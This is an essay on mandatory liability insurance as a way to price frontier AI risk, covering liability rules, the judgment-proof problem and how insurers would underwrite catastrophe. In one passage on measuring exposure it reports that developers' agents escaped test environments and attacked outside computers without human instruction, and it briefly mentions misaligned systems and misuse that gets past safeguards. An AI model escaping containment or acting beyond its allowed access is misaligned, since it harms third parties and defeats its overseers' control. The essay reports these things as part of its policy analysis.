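# Mandatory liability insurance as a way to price the risks of frontier AI

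## How an insurance premium could put a price on AI risk

Mandatory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold a policy that pays for harm the policyholder does to other people. Nearly every US state requires it of car owners, and federal law has required it of nuclear power producers since 1957. Some economists and lawyers want to extend it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They want to make sure that victims get paid and to give developers a financial reason to reduce risk. An insurer must quote a price before it takes on a risk. If that price rises and falls with the danger of what a developer is doing, the developer pays for the danger while it can still reduce it, and no government agency has to work out the amount.

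The economist Robin Hanson made an early proposal of this kind in *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for an AI system becoming very powerful very fast). He wanted developers to pay for harm from such a system, plus extra damages, whether or not they were careless, and to be required to carry insurance if the harm could exceed their wealth. A forum reply with the same title suggested that the most ambitious AI labs should have to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, because whoever would have to pay for the damage has better incentives to study the risks than politicians or bureaucrats have.

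### The cost that falls on strangers

In *The limits of liability* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil writes that when a company builds a more capable model, the company and its customers get most of the benefit, while most of the risk falls on people who have no choice in the matter. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to the developer and its customers, and has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage to everyone else. The expected harm is $100 million, so the release leaves the world $50 million worse off on average, but a developer that bears none of the harm will still go ahead.

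Customer demand does not solve the problem of harm to third parties. Power tool manufacturers have to compete on safety because buyers don't want to be injured. But a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks another firm's computers may not harm the developer's customers at all (Weil, 2026, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Nor can the potential victims pay the developer to be careful, as a neighbour might pay a factory to fit a smoke filter, because in most accidents between strangers, the victims do not know in advance who will injure them (Shavell, 2005, *Liability for Accidents*).

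### Why not simply tax the risk

The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist A. C. Pigou, which equals the harm an activity does to others. In the example above, the tax would be $100 million, and the developer would drop the release. The difficulty is that someone in government has to estimate the $100 million figure.

Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, illustrates this difficulty with oil tankers. The expected harm from a voyage depends on the strength of the hull and on how much fishing and tourism a spill would ruin. A tax office cannot observe most of that, so it taxes what it can count, such as the amount of oil carried. In Shavell's model, its best option is a single rate equal to the average expected harm per unit. Owners of safe ships then carry too little oil and owners of dangerous ships carry too much. The tax also gives owners no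 reason to train the crew or hire a pilot boat, because they owe the same amount either way. Under liability, the state only has to measure the damage after a spill, and the shipowner, who knows the ship, estimates the risk beforehand.

A tax on the computing power used to train a model would have the same defect. Two developers that used the same amount would owe the same tax, even if one tested its model for months and the other for a weekend.

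Liability has its own weakness, because people who cause harm are not always sued. If victims sue only three times in four, the injurer expects to pay for only three quarters of the harm and so takes too little care. Shavell shows that liability beats the tax only when the probability of suit is above a threshold. The best policy in the model combines full liability with a tax to make up for the harm for which no one is sued.

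Whether a tax or liability suits AI better depends partly on how easily courts could trace the harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with climate change. A tax makes sense for carbon dioxide because a tonne of it is easy to measure and its contribution to the overall damage is fairly well understood, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil expects the reverse with AI. The risk added by a given decision at an AI lab is hard to measure, but any harm will probably be traceable to an identifiable system and the company behind it. Weil concedes that the tracing would be imperfect.

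Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a state policy paper, call an AI risk tax impractical because it is not feasible to measure AI risk in advance. That objection would also rule out insurance, since an insurer has to estimate the risk before it can set a premium. A stronger argument is that an insurer has its own money at stake in getting the estimate right. A tax official who sets the rate at half the true risk loses nothing. An insurer that does the same pays out more in claims than it collected, and one that charges double loses the client to a competitor. An insurer can also consider things that would be hard to write into a tax code, such as how a particular company guards its models, and can revise the price every year.

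Let *x* be what a developer spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. The best spending level for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. A developer that must pay for all the harm faces the same total, so it chooses that level. If it buys full insurance from a company that can see its precautions and charges the expected claims, *p(x)h*, its costs are still *x + p(x)h*. It therefore still chooses that level, and the premium acts as a Pigouvian tax.

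If an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, the fair premium is $20 million a year. Better containment that cuts the chance to 1% lowers the premium to $10 million, so the developer buys it if it costs $4 million a year. At $15 million a year the developer would decline, and this would be the right decision because the containment would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent.

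A developer that is certain to pay its own debts would face these incentives without insurance, so the case for a mandate rests on developers that might not be able to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how premiums bring expected losses forward and spread them over time, so that a firm with limited assets starts paying for them now. Cristian Trout is a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that has a commercial interest in the market and employs several of the leading proponents of AI insurance. Trout states that the company did not fund this research.

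### Five premises

Put together, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Courts would make the developer pay for the harm its models do.
2. The developer and its insurer have enough money to pay.
3. The premium follows that developer's own hazard.
4. Insurers will sell enough cover.
5. Developers change their behaviour in response to the price.

Whether courts would make the developer pay depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful. A demolition firm that uses explosives, for example, pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however well it laid the charges. Under negligence, people pay only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, such as when a driver runs a red light and hits someone. Negligence is the dominant rule. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary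 of his own research, lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main ways in which current US law falls short on AI.

To see how the choice of liability rule affects a premium, it helps to separate care level (how cautiously someone does something) from activity level (how much of it they do). For a motorist, care is how attentively they drive and activity is how many miles they drive. Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence can both produce the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly, but that negligence produces too much activity. Even a careful driver occasionally hits someone. Under negligence the victim bears that loss, so the driver has no reason to consider it when deciding whether to make a trip.

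In AI, the harm that remains despite reasonable care could be large. Weil stresses that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a developer might follow every established practice and still cause a disaster. Under a negligence rule, an insurer would charge for the chance that a court finds the developer careless, but not for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Inventing a precaution that no court yet expects would not lower the developer's premium.

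Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect, if the gain in safety is smaller than the rise in what they pay to insure themselves against injury. This is a serious point about whether strict liability is good policy overall, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that a premium under negligence omits part of the harm.

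A company that does not expect to pay for harming people has no reason to buy insurance against having to pay. Weil and Arnold made this point in April 2025, in comments on a draft that a working group had published in March at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The drafters had listed insurance among the ways to make companies bear the costs they put on society, writing that "incentivizing insurance may mold market forces to better prioritize public safety". Weil and Arnold replied that insurance does this only if companies are liable for the harm they cause.

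Weil and Arnold think that requiring a company to buy insurance would not help if the company faced little liability. If a state required every developer to hold a $1 billion policy, but a separate law shielded from lawsuits any developer that published a safety plan, insurers would expect almost no claims. Competition would push the premium down towards the cost of the paperwork, even though the models were as dangerous as before. Weil and Arnold say that gaps in existing law, federal law that overrides state law, and under-enforcement, among other things, can have the same effect. They asked the group drafting *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to add "clear liability rules, especially for harms to non-users" to a sentence in the draft. The final version (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out that June, and Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps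 AI Liability* (2025) complained that it still contained no substantive treatment of liability.

**The developer and its insurer can pay.** Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Liability beyond the value of those assets does not deter it, which is the main reason for making insurance compulsory.

**The premium depends on the developer's own risk.** Insurance can easily make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A warehouse owner with full fire cover, for example, has less reason to maintain the sprinklers. Insurers limit this by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss, inspecting, refusing to cover high-risk customers, and charging less to customers who take precautions. All but the first require the insurer to know what the customer is doing.

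Shavell finds that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe a firm's precautions and adjust the premium to match. When they cannot, forcing the firm to buy more cover weakens its remaining incentive to take care, and the state might even do better to ban liability insurance altogether. The need for insurers to observe and price precautions is probably the weakest point in the argument as it applies to AI. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in Lawfare, based on the record of cyber insurance, that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce the risk.

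Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that even a crude premium does some good. An insurer who knows only a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys its models can still charge more for more deployment, which discourages excessive activity. That is true, but such a premium is very close to Shavell's tax on barrels of oil, because it prices quantity and does not reward care. If this were the best that insurers could manage, they would lose much of their advantage over a tax official.

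Insurers would also take longer to discover pricing mistakes when losses are rare. Motor insurers see thousands of claims a year and correct their prices quickly. An insurer that charges half the right price to cover a loss with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of going fifty years without a claim on that policy. Meanwhile, it wins business from more cautious rivals. Trout lists underpricing to gain market share among the failures that sceptics have documented. The threat of losing money therefore disciplines insurers most when harms happen fairly often. Weil accepts a version of this limit, and claims that the premium would be a reliable signal only where the insurer's own capital is at stake.

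Using premiums to price AI risk depends on insurers selling enough cover. Their capacity, the amount of risk they are able and willing to carry, was already short in January 2026. Trout reported then that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much cover as they needed, even for lawsuits over harms far smaller than the catastrophes that experts warn about.

**Developers respond to the price.** Weil argues that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums in proportion to its risks, and that the system is working if a company has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. Even a rich developer has a financial reason to take many precautions rather than just pay the higher premium. The developer in the example above saves $6 million a year by installing the containment, a saving worth having whether its revenue is $100 million or $50 billion.

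Precautions that take time are harder to encourage through premiums. Trout describes the leading companies as locked in a race in which the winner takes most of the market. If a two-month delay for testing costs a developer $500 million in lost customers, the developer will not wait just to save $10 million on its premium. Most of those customers would go to a rival, so the delay costs society much less than it costs the developer. Even a premium that reflected the risk perfectly would not correct that difference.

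### What goes into a premium

A premium consists of expected claims and a loading. Expected claims are the probability of each possible loss multiplied by what the insurer would pay for it, summed over all possible losses. They make up most of the premium in most ordinary insurance. The loading pays for expenses, the capital that the insurer must keep in reserve, and uncertainty. If a policy has a 1% yearly chance of costing the insurer $1 billion, the expected claims are $10 million a year. If the insurer charges $20 million a year, the loading is $10 million, and the loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums earned) would be 50% over a very long run.

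Only the part of the premium that covers expected claims corresponds to a Pigouvian tax. The rest, called the loading, may be the larger part for a new and poorly understood risk. Insurers must hold a lot of capital to cover rare, very large losses, and the investors who supply it want a return. Insurers also charge extra when they cannot tell how large the risk is. Weil sees a benefit in this surcharge, because a developer could reduce it by letting outsiders examine its systems, so it would act as a tax on opacity. This seems right for uncertainty that a developer can resolve, but some of the uncertainty is about the technology itself, and no single company can remove it. That part of the loading would fall on careful and careless developers alike, and it would make AI development more expensive without making any particular precaution more attractive.

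### What public bodies would still have to decide

Several public decisions would shape the premium before any insurer calculated it. Supporters often describe the scheme as one in which no regulator has to estimate damages, which is accurate in the sense that nobody in government would need to calculate how likely a given model is to cause a given amount of harm.

Legislatures and courts would choose the liability rule and decide which harms it covers. Weil doubts that anyone could successfully sue over AI-generated election misinformation, or over harms caused less directly, as when one lab publishes details of its model, a competitor catches up, and the leading labs respond by cutting corners. Harms like these would add nothing to a premium, however serious. Nor would harms that the policy excludes, so a mandate would have to specify which exclusions it allows.

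Someone must also set the policy's limit, the most it will pay. Consider a developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $110 million a year. With a limit of $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $11 million a year, so nine tenths of the expected harm has no effect on the premium. With a limit of $10 billion, the insurer expects to pay $20 million.

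Weil argues that officials could set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers are solvent without judging which models are safe. That is true if the minimum is the same for every model. But in his earlier article, Weil wanted the required cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A public body would then have to decide how capable each model is and roughly how much damage it could do, though it could save real effort by leaving insurers to estimate the probability of that damage.

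Finally, courts would put a value on the losses. A death has no market price, unlike a wrecked car. Shavell notes that damages for a death tend to be based on the victim's lost future earnings, discounted for how far off they were, which makes damages low for children and old people. He suggests that the state could collect a fine on top of the damages, which would strengthen the incentive to take care without changing what families receive. Without such an addition, insurers would base premiums on the damages they expected courts to award. A developer whose model mainly endangered people in nursing homes would then get a lower quote than one whose model endangered the same number of people in mid-career.

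## Why liability alone undercharges for catastrophe

A company can't pay more than it has, even if a court orders it to. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this limit weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 loses all of it whether they cause $30,000 of damage or $100,000, so they have no financial reason to care which happens.

Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *L* the loss to other people and *A* the firm's assets. Under strict liability the firm expects to pay *p* × min(*L*, *A*), where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the two. When the loss is smaller than the firm's assets, this equals the full expected harm, *p* × *L*. Harm beyond *A* doesn't affect the firm's choices.

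Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer can pay no more than its assets, so its expected payment is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. If the disaster happened, its victims would recover 5% of their losses.

Now suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster. It reduces the expected harm by $5 billion, so it is well worth taking. But it saves the developer only $0.25 billion in expected payments, so the developer turns it down. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400 billion at stake.

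The same gap distorts the developer's decision about whether to run the project at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. If the AI project above were worth $4 billion a year to the developer and its customers, the developer would go ahead, and the world would be $6 billion a year worse off on average.

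The gap is smaller under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, a precaution only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. If courts treated the $2 billion precaution as part of reasonable care, the developer would compare its cost with the whole expected payment, 1% of its assets, and would comply if it had at least $200 billion to lose. A developer with $50 billion would still ignore the standard, since its expected payment would be only $500 million. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, citing its flexibility and its sensitivity to the benefits that AI brings to outsiders. However, the advantage of negligence in Shavell's model depends on courts knowing which precaution to require.

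Trout discusses an objection by the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would have gone to its victims anyway, so limited assets make precautions cheaper for the firm. For rare disasters the discount is tiny, about $10 million on a $2 billion precaution in one example. Trout also reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects how real firms behave.

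### What compulsory cover adds

Cover has to be compulsory because a firm in this position would not choose to insure itself fully. Shavell points out that if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for damages they could never have paid themselves. The developer would have to spend at least $10 billion a year on full cover to avoid an expected payment of $0.5 billion. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average return buys no cover, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

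Suppose the law makes the developer hold $20 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, and the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and sets the premium equal to expected claims. The premium is $0.2 billion a year without the precaution and $0.1 billion with it. The developer now saves $0.35 billion by taking the precaution, which is still far less than $2 billion.

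| Cover on top of assets | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Developer's total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $0.25 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $350 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.75 billion | $2 billion |
| $950 billion | $9.5 billion | $4.75 billion | $5 billion |

The developer breaks even on the precaution only when its insurance cover reaches $350 billion. At $950 billion, the cover and the developer's assets together equal the harm, so the precaution saves it as much as it saves society.

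These savings disappear if the insurer cannot see the precaution. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows that cover can then slightly weaken a firm's incentive to take the precaution, even if a disaster would bankrupt the firm with or without cover, because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. With $350 billion of cover and a flat premium of $3.5 billion, the developer has $46.5 billion left to lose, and its saving from the precaution falls from $250 million to about $233 million.

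The effect of a mandate also depends on its wording. Shavell writes that the usual kind of law requires a firm's insurance cover and assets to add up to at least a certain sum. A firm whose assets already exceed that sum doesn't need to buy insurance, and in his model it buys none. A $20 billion requirement in this form would have no effect on a developer with $50 billion in assets. To change that developer's incentives, lawmakers would have to require cover in addition to assets, or set the total much higher.

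An alternative to mandatory insurance is to require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell's earlier paper explains that such a requirement shuts out firms that could easily pay for the harm they do on average. He describes a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule that only companies with $1 trillion in assets may train frontier models would limit the field to a few giants and would not make them more careful.

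### Whether today's developers could pay

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tests whether real developers have this problem by examining which of them could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could feasibly cover.

The large technology groups passed easily. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the start-ups did not pass. Mistral, a French developer, had annualised revenue of about $30 million and was valued at about $6 billion. Much of what such companies own is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, including algorithms, a brand and the know-how of staff who can leave for a competitor.

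OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before. Trout thought investors might give OpenAI the money to pay a judgment, or might rush to sell their shares and push it into bankruptcy. Anthropic was worth around $60 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would have been a third of its value.

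Valuations like these can change quickly, and a company's result on Trout's test changes with them. In mid-2025, the large technology groups each had a market value in the low trillions of dollars. If a start-up grew to be worth $1.75 trillion, a $20 billion judgment would be little more than 1% of its value, and the start-up would probably pass the test as easily as those groups did.

A valuation that high would also weaken a common claim about how much harm it would take to bankrupt a developer. An article in Lawfare used Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, as a benchmark and said that no AI firm was likely to be able to cover a catastrophe of that size alone. A company worth $1.75 trillion could raise $125 billion by selling new shares worth about 7% of its value, if investors still wanted them.

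### What is left after the disaster

That proviso matters because market value is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, not cash the company holds. After a disaster, the company would have to borrow, sell assets or issue shares to pay a very large judgment.

Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion causes $1 trillion of harm. Customers cancel, governments restrict its models and researchers resign, leaving the business worth $100 billion before anyone has sued. The company cannot raise $1 trillion by issuing shares, because new investors would be buying into a business that owes ten times what it is worth. The victims can collect at most $100 billion.

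The shareholders, however, have lost their entire $1.75 trillion, $1.65 trillion of it to the disaster and the rest to the judgment. Lost market value compensates nobody, but the prospect of losing it gives shareholders a reason to want precautions. Halving a 1% chance of losing $1.75 trillion is worth $8.75 billion a year to them, more than the $5 billion it is worth to society. They would therefore pay $2 billion for the precaution that the $50 billion developer refused.

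If the business keeps its value after the disaster, the judgment can take up to $1 trillion from it, and the precaution is still worth at least $5 billion a year to shareholders. So for a company this valuable, liability undercharges only when the harm exceeds the company's entire value, assuming that victims can collect that value and that managers act in the shareholders' interest.

Victims often cannot reach a parent company's assets. The law normally treats a subsidiary as a separate company, so a parent can lose what it invested in the subsidiary but does not owe the subsidiary's debts. Suppose a group with $400 billion in assets moves its AI lab into a subsidiary with $10 billion. If the group can lose only the subsidiary, the $2 billion precaution saves it $50 million a year, instead of the $2 billion a year it would have saved before the move. Trout's figures for Alphabet and the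 others cover whole groups, so a court could reach those amounts only if the parent company itself is liable.

Trout considered xAI less likely to be judgment-proof than most start-ups, partly because it was backed by Elon Musk, who was worth about $374 billion. Musk might well choose to rescue the company, but as a shareholder he would not owe its debts unless a court set aside the legal separation between him and the company, known as piercing the corporate veil.

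Shavell lists piercing the corporate veil among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem. It works best when the owner can control how careful the company is, as a parent that appoints the lab's managers usually can. A passive investor with 2% of the shares would find that harder. Shavell's later paper cites work by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman suggesting that businesses exposed to another firm's liability may respond by reducing their own capital so that they have less to lose.

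Bankruptcy shrinks the sum further, because lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data centre, generally collect from those assets before accident victims do. If the developer with $50 billion in assets has borrowed $40 billion against them, only $10 billion is left for its victims. Such borrowing can even appeal to a firm that does dangerous things, since it leaves less for a court to take. In the formula, *A* should therefore be the amount that victims could collect after the disaster, plus whatever the disaster itself would cost the owners. The company's value the day before is only an upper limit on *A*.

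### Harm beyond any possible award

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too severe for compensation to be feasible. In an interview with AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explained that compensation could fail because nobody was left alive to sue, the courts had stopped functioning, or the award was larger than the company and its insurers could pay.

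An AI system could cause more harm than its developer is worth without ending civilisation. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) gives the example of a system that kills a million people. US regulators value a life at around $10 million when they weigh costs and benefits, though Weil notes that courts tend to use somewhat lower figures. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion, nearly six times the value of a $1.75 trillion company.

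Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares an AI catastrophe with COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and suggests that someone might use AI to release an even more destructive virus. If an AI system had a 1% chance each year of causing $16 trillion of harm, a precaution that halved the chance would be worth $80 billion a year to society. It would be worth at most $8.75 billion a year to the owners of a $1.75 trillion company, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. They would reject a precaution that cost $20 billion a year, even though it would prevent four times that much expected harm.

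Whether *most* of the expected harm is beyond the reach of liability depends on how likely the worst outcomes are. Suppose a $1.75 trillion developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $16 trillion. The expected harm is $17 billion a year, and the developer has at most $2.75 billion of it at stake, or about 16%. If the $16 trillion disaster has a one-in-a-million chance instead, the expected harm is about $1.02 billion and the developer faces nearly all of it. So Weil is right if the worst outcomes are anywhere near as likely as one in a thousand, but wrong in this example if they are as rare as one in a million. Trout observes that experts have little consensus about catastrophic risk from AI, although many think frontier systems could soon cause major catastrophes.

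In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) listed the judgment-proof problem first among the reasons for an insurance mandate. By December 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that solving this problem was not the main way insurance could make frontier developers safer. He now thinks other distortions, such as the race for market share, matter as much or more.

To support this, Trout asks readers whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. His gut feeling is that they would not. That seems right, but the judgment-proof model predicts the same thing. If the developer with $50 billion had to hold an extra $80 billion, the precaution would save it $0.65 billion a year, and it would still refuse to spend $2 billion. So we can't tell from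 the thought experiment whether executives are indifferent to liability or whether $80 billion is just too little compared with a $1 trillion disaster.

Much of the disagreement between Trout and Weil comes from the size of harm each has in mind. Trout's test shows that the richest developers could pay for the first $20 billion of damage themselves, so a policy of that size would hardly increase what they have at stake. Weil, who is worried about harms hundreds of times larger, wrote in July 2026 that the largest harms greatly exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation, and that judgments beyond that value "deter nothing". Both can be right, in which case the judgment-proof problem remains serious for the largest developers, but $20 billion of insurance would do little to solve it.

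They may also disagree about how much safety developers can buy by spending more. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed capping developers' liability, and he expected that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful. The $2 billion precaution is a counterexample, since a developer under strict liability would pay for it only with at least $400 billion at stake. It is unclear whether real precautions are like this. Fixing a known security hole is cheap, and a developer might do it with only a few billion dollars at risk. Holding back a finished model for six months could cost billions in lost revenue, so a company would need far more at stake before it chose to wait.

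Mandatory insurance adds only as much money for damages as the insurer can pay. An insurer that promises $20 billion but could find only $5 billion after a disaster has only $5 billion at stake, so it has no reason to charge for the other $15 billion. Weil accepts that insurers also could not pay the full damages from the most extreme catastrophes. He would therefore set the coverage requirement at a level that private capital can pay. For larger harms, he would rely on other measures, including punitive damages after near misses.

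## How an insurer would set a premium for a frontier developer

Trout's preferred mandate would require a few frontier developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophes. Before selling such a policy, an insurer's underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, would have to settle what counts as a loss and how much activity the policy covers. They would then estimate how frequent and how large losses would be, add a loading, and write the limit, exclusions and conditions into the contract.

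### Defining the loss

A liability policy pays when a court finds the policyholder liable or the insurer settles, so an underwriter has to predict lawsuits as well as accidents. Trout points out that a company can reduce its liability without preventing any harm, for example by destroying records of its carelessness. A report on how testers broke a model's safeguards helps the developer fix the model, but it could also help a victim prove negligence, so an insurer might prefer that nobody write it. Strict liability mostly removes this problem, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

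The contract also has to specify which year's policy pays. Suppose an AI agent causes a data leak at a bank in 2027, and the customers sue in 2029. An occurrence policy covers incidents that happen while it is in force, so the 2027 insurer pays. This type of policy can leave an insurer liable for decades. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive while it is in force, so the 2029 insurer pays.

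The amount an insurer owes also depends on whether the policy counts related claims as one loss or many. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. Suppose a faulty update makes 3,000 customers' agents delete files, costing each customer $500,000, and the developer's policy pays at most $5 million per loss. The insurer owes $5 million if the update counts as one loss, but $1.5 billion if each customer counts separately.

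The customer may also say that the agent was defective, while the developer says that the customer set it up badly or gave it too much access (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Without detailed logs of what the agent did, it is often impossible to tell who is right.

### Measuring exposure

Underwriters need a unit of activity to charge for, such as miles driven in motor insurance. For AI, Trout and colleagues recommend tracking how much a company uses the technology, in addition to its revenue or headcount. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents rose about fourfold and their index of AI use rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They caution that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

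Customer use is a poor measure of a frontier developer's most dangerous activity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked companies' computers without direct human instruction, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). A premium based only on sales would not change if a developer ran twice as many tests like these. An underwriter would also want to know how many agents the developer runs internally, which systems they can access, and how many people can copy the model.

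### Past claims and causal models

Insurers usually estimate expected claims from what similar customers have cost before. If 100,000 cars produced 5,000 claims averaging $4,000 each, the expected claims are $200 per car. This works because there are many cars and next year's drivers will be much like last year's.

Frontier developers are few, have no history of catastrophe claims, and change their products quickly. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year.

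Past claims could even mislead an insurer about future risk. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect fewer accidents caused by incompetence as models improve, but more danger from misuse and from misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with those of their users. The record so far fits this. Incidents per unit of use seem to be falling, but the most serious cases have gone from a refund policy invented by an Air Canada chatbot to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that priced only on frequency would lower its premiums even as the potential severity of claims increased.

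Insurers often enter a new market by selling small policies and waiting for claims. Trout argues that this isn't feasible for new kinds of catastrophe, where insurers tend to leave the market instead. If they have to offer cover, they need a causal model, which estimates the probability of each step that leads to a loss.

Suppose an underwriter expects criminals to make 20 serious attempts a year to attack a power grid using a developer's model. Each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, and an attacker who gets past them has a 2% chance of causing a major blackout. After a blackout, there is a 50% chance that a court holds the developer liable. Multiplying these numbers gives a 1% chance of a claim each year. If better safeguards cut the 5% to 2.5%, the chance of a claim falls to 0.5%.

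A causal model can therefore give a developer credit for a precaution before any claims have been filed. But all four numbers in the model are partly guesswork. If each is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of sixteen.

The underwriter also has to think of the grid attack before pricing it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats the failure to imagine such scenarios as the main weakness of current AI risk analysis, and proposes that some people write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. It recommends keeping the two jobs independent, presumably because someone who has worked to make a disaster sound plausible is a poor judge of its probability. Trout concludes from other industries that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of, but have suffered ruinous losses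 from ones they overlooked.

### Which harms are insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out eight criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk. They concern the randomness of losses, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, whether the customer knows more than the insurer, the premium, the limits on cover, and compatibility with public policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses these into six and applies them to eight AI risks. Hallucination, in which a model makes up false information, meets all six. The failure of an AI model that many companies depend on does not meet three: independence, a bounded loss and an affordable premium.

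The same six criteria can be applied to a faulty agent that deletes a customer's files and to the attack on the power grid.

| Criterion | Faulty agent | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Partly: attackers choose when and where |
| Insurers can estimate probability and size | Mostly, from tests and use | Barely |
| Losses are independent | For one customer, yes; for the developer, often not | No: attackers can reuse a method on several grids |
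| The largest loss is bounded | Usually | Only by the policy's limit |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Yes | Perhaps, at a low limit |
| The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose | Yes | Yes, but cover could weaken its reasons to improve safeguards |

The faulty agent is much easier to insure, though its developer is harder to cover than a business that uses it. A shop's insurer can treat a mistake by the shop's agent as a separate accident, but the developer's insurer has to allow for one bad update affecting thousands of shops on the same day. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so even ordinary harms could lead to a very large number of claims at once.

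An AI-powered attack on an electric grid would be hard to insure by almost every criterion. Weil and colleagues warn that such attacks could destroy grids, and that damages from AI failures in critical infrastructure could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If a blackout did $200 billion of damage, a $2 billion policy would cover 1% of it. Insurers also find crime hard to price because criminals adapt, and Trout and colleagues expect insurers always to struggle with the criminal misuse of AI.

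Failing some of these criteria doesn't make cover impossible. It means that insurers will charge more, offer less, or refuse.

### What the cover would cost

Insurers often quote a price as a percentage of the policy's limit. Trout gives typical yearly prices of 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for insurance against errors by technology companies. Insurers told him informally that they might charge about 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI risks.

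Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that uses up a $2 billion limit, and no chance of a smaller one. Expected claims are $20 million a year. At 6% to 10% of the limit, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million, so the loading would be $100 million to $180 million. Over a very long run, the insurer would pay out only 10% to 17% of its premiums in claims.

These figures extrapolate beyond the evidence, because the insurers were talking about limits of a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects that without government intervention, there might be no sellers for limits much above $500 million. A high price also doesn't prove that the loading is large. An insurer that charges 6% might believe the chance of a loss is 1% and want a big margin, or it might believe the chance is 5%.

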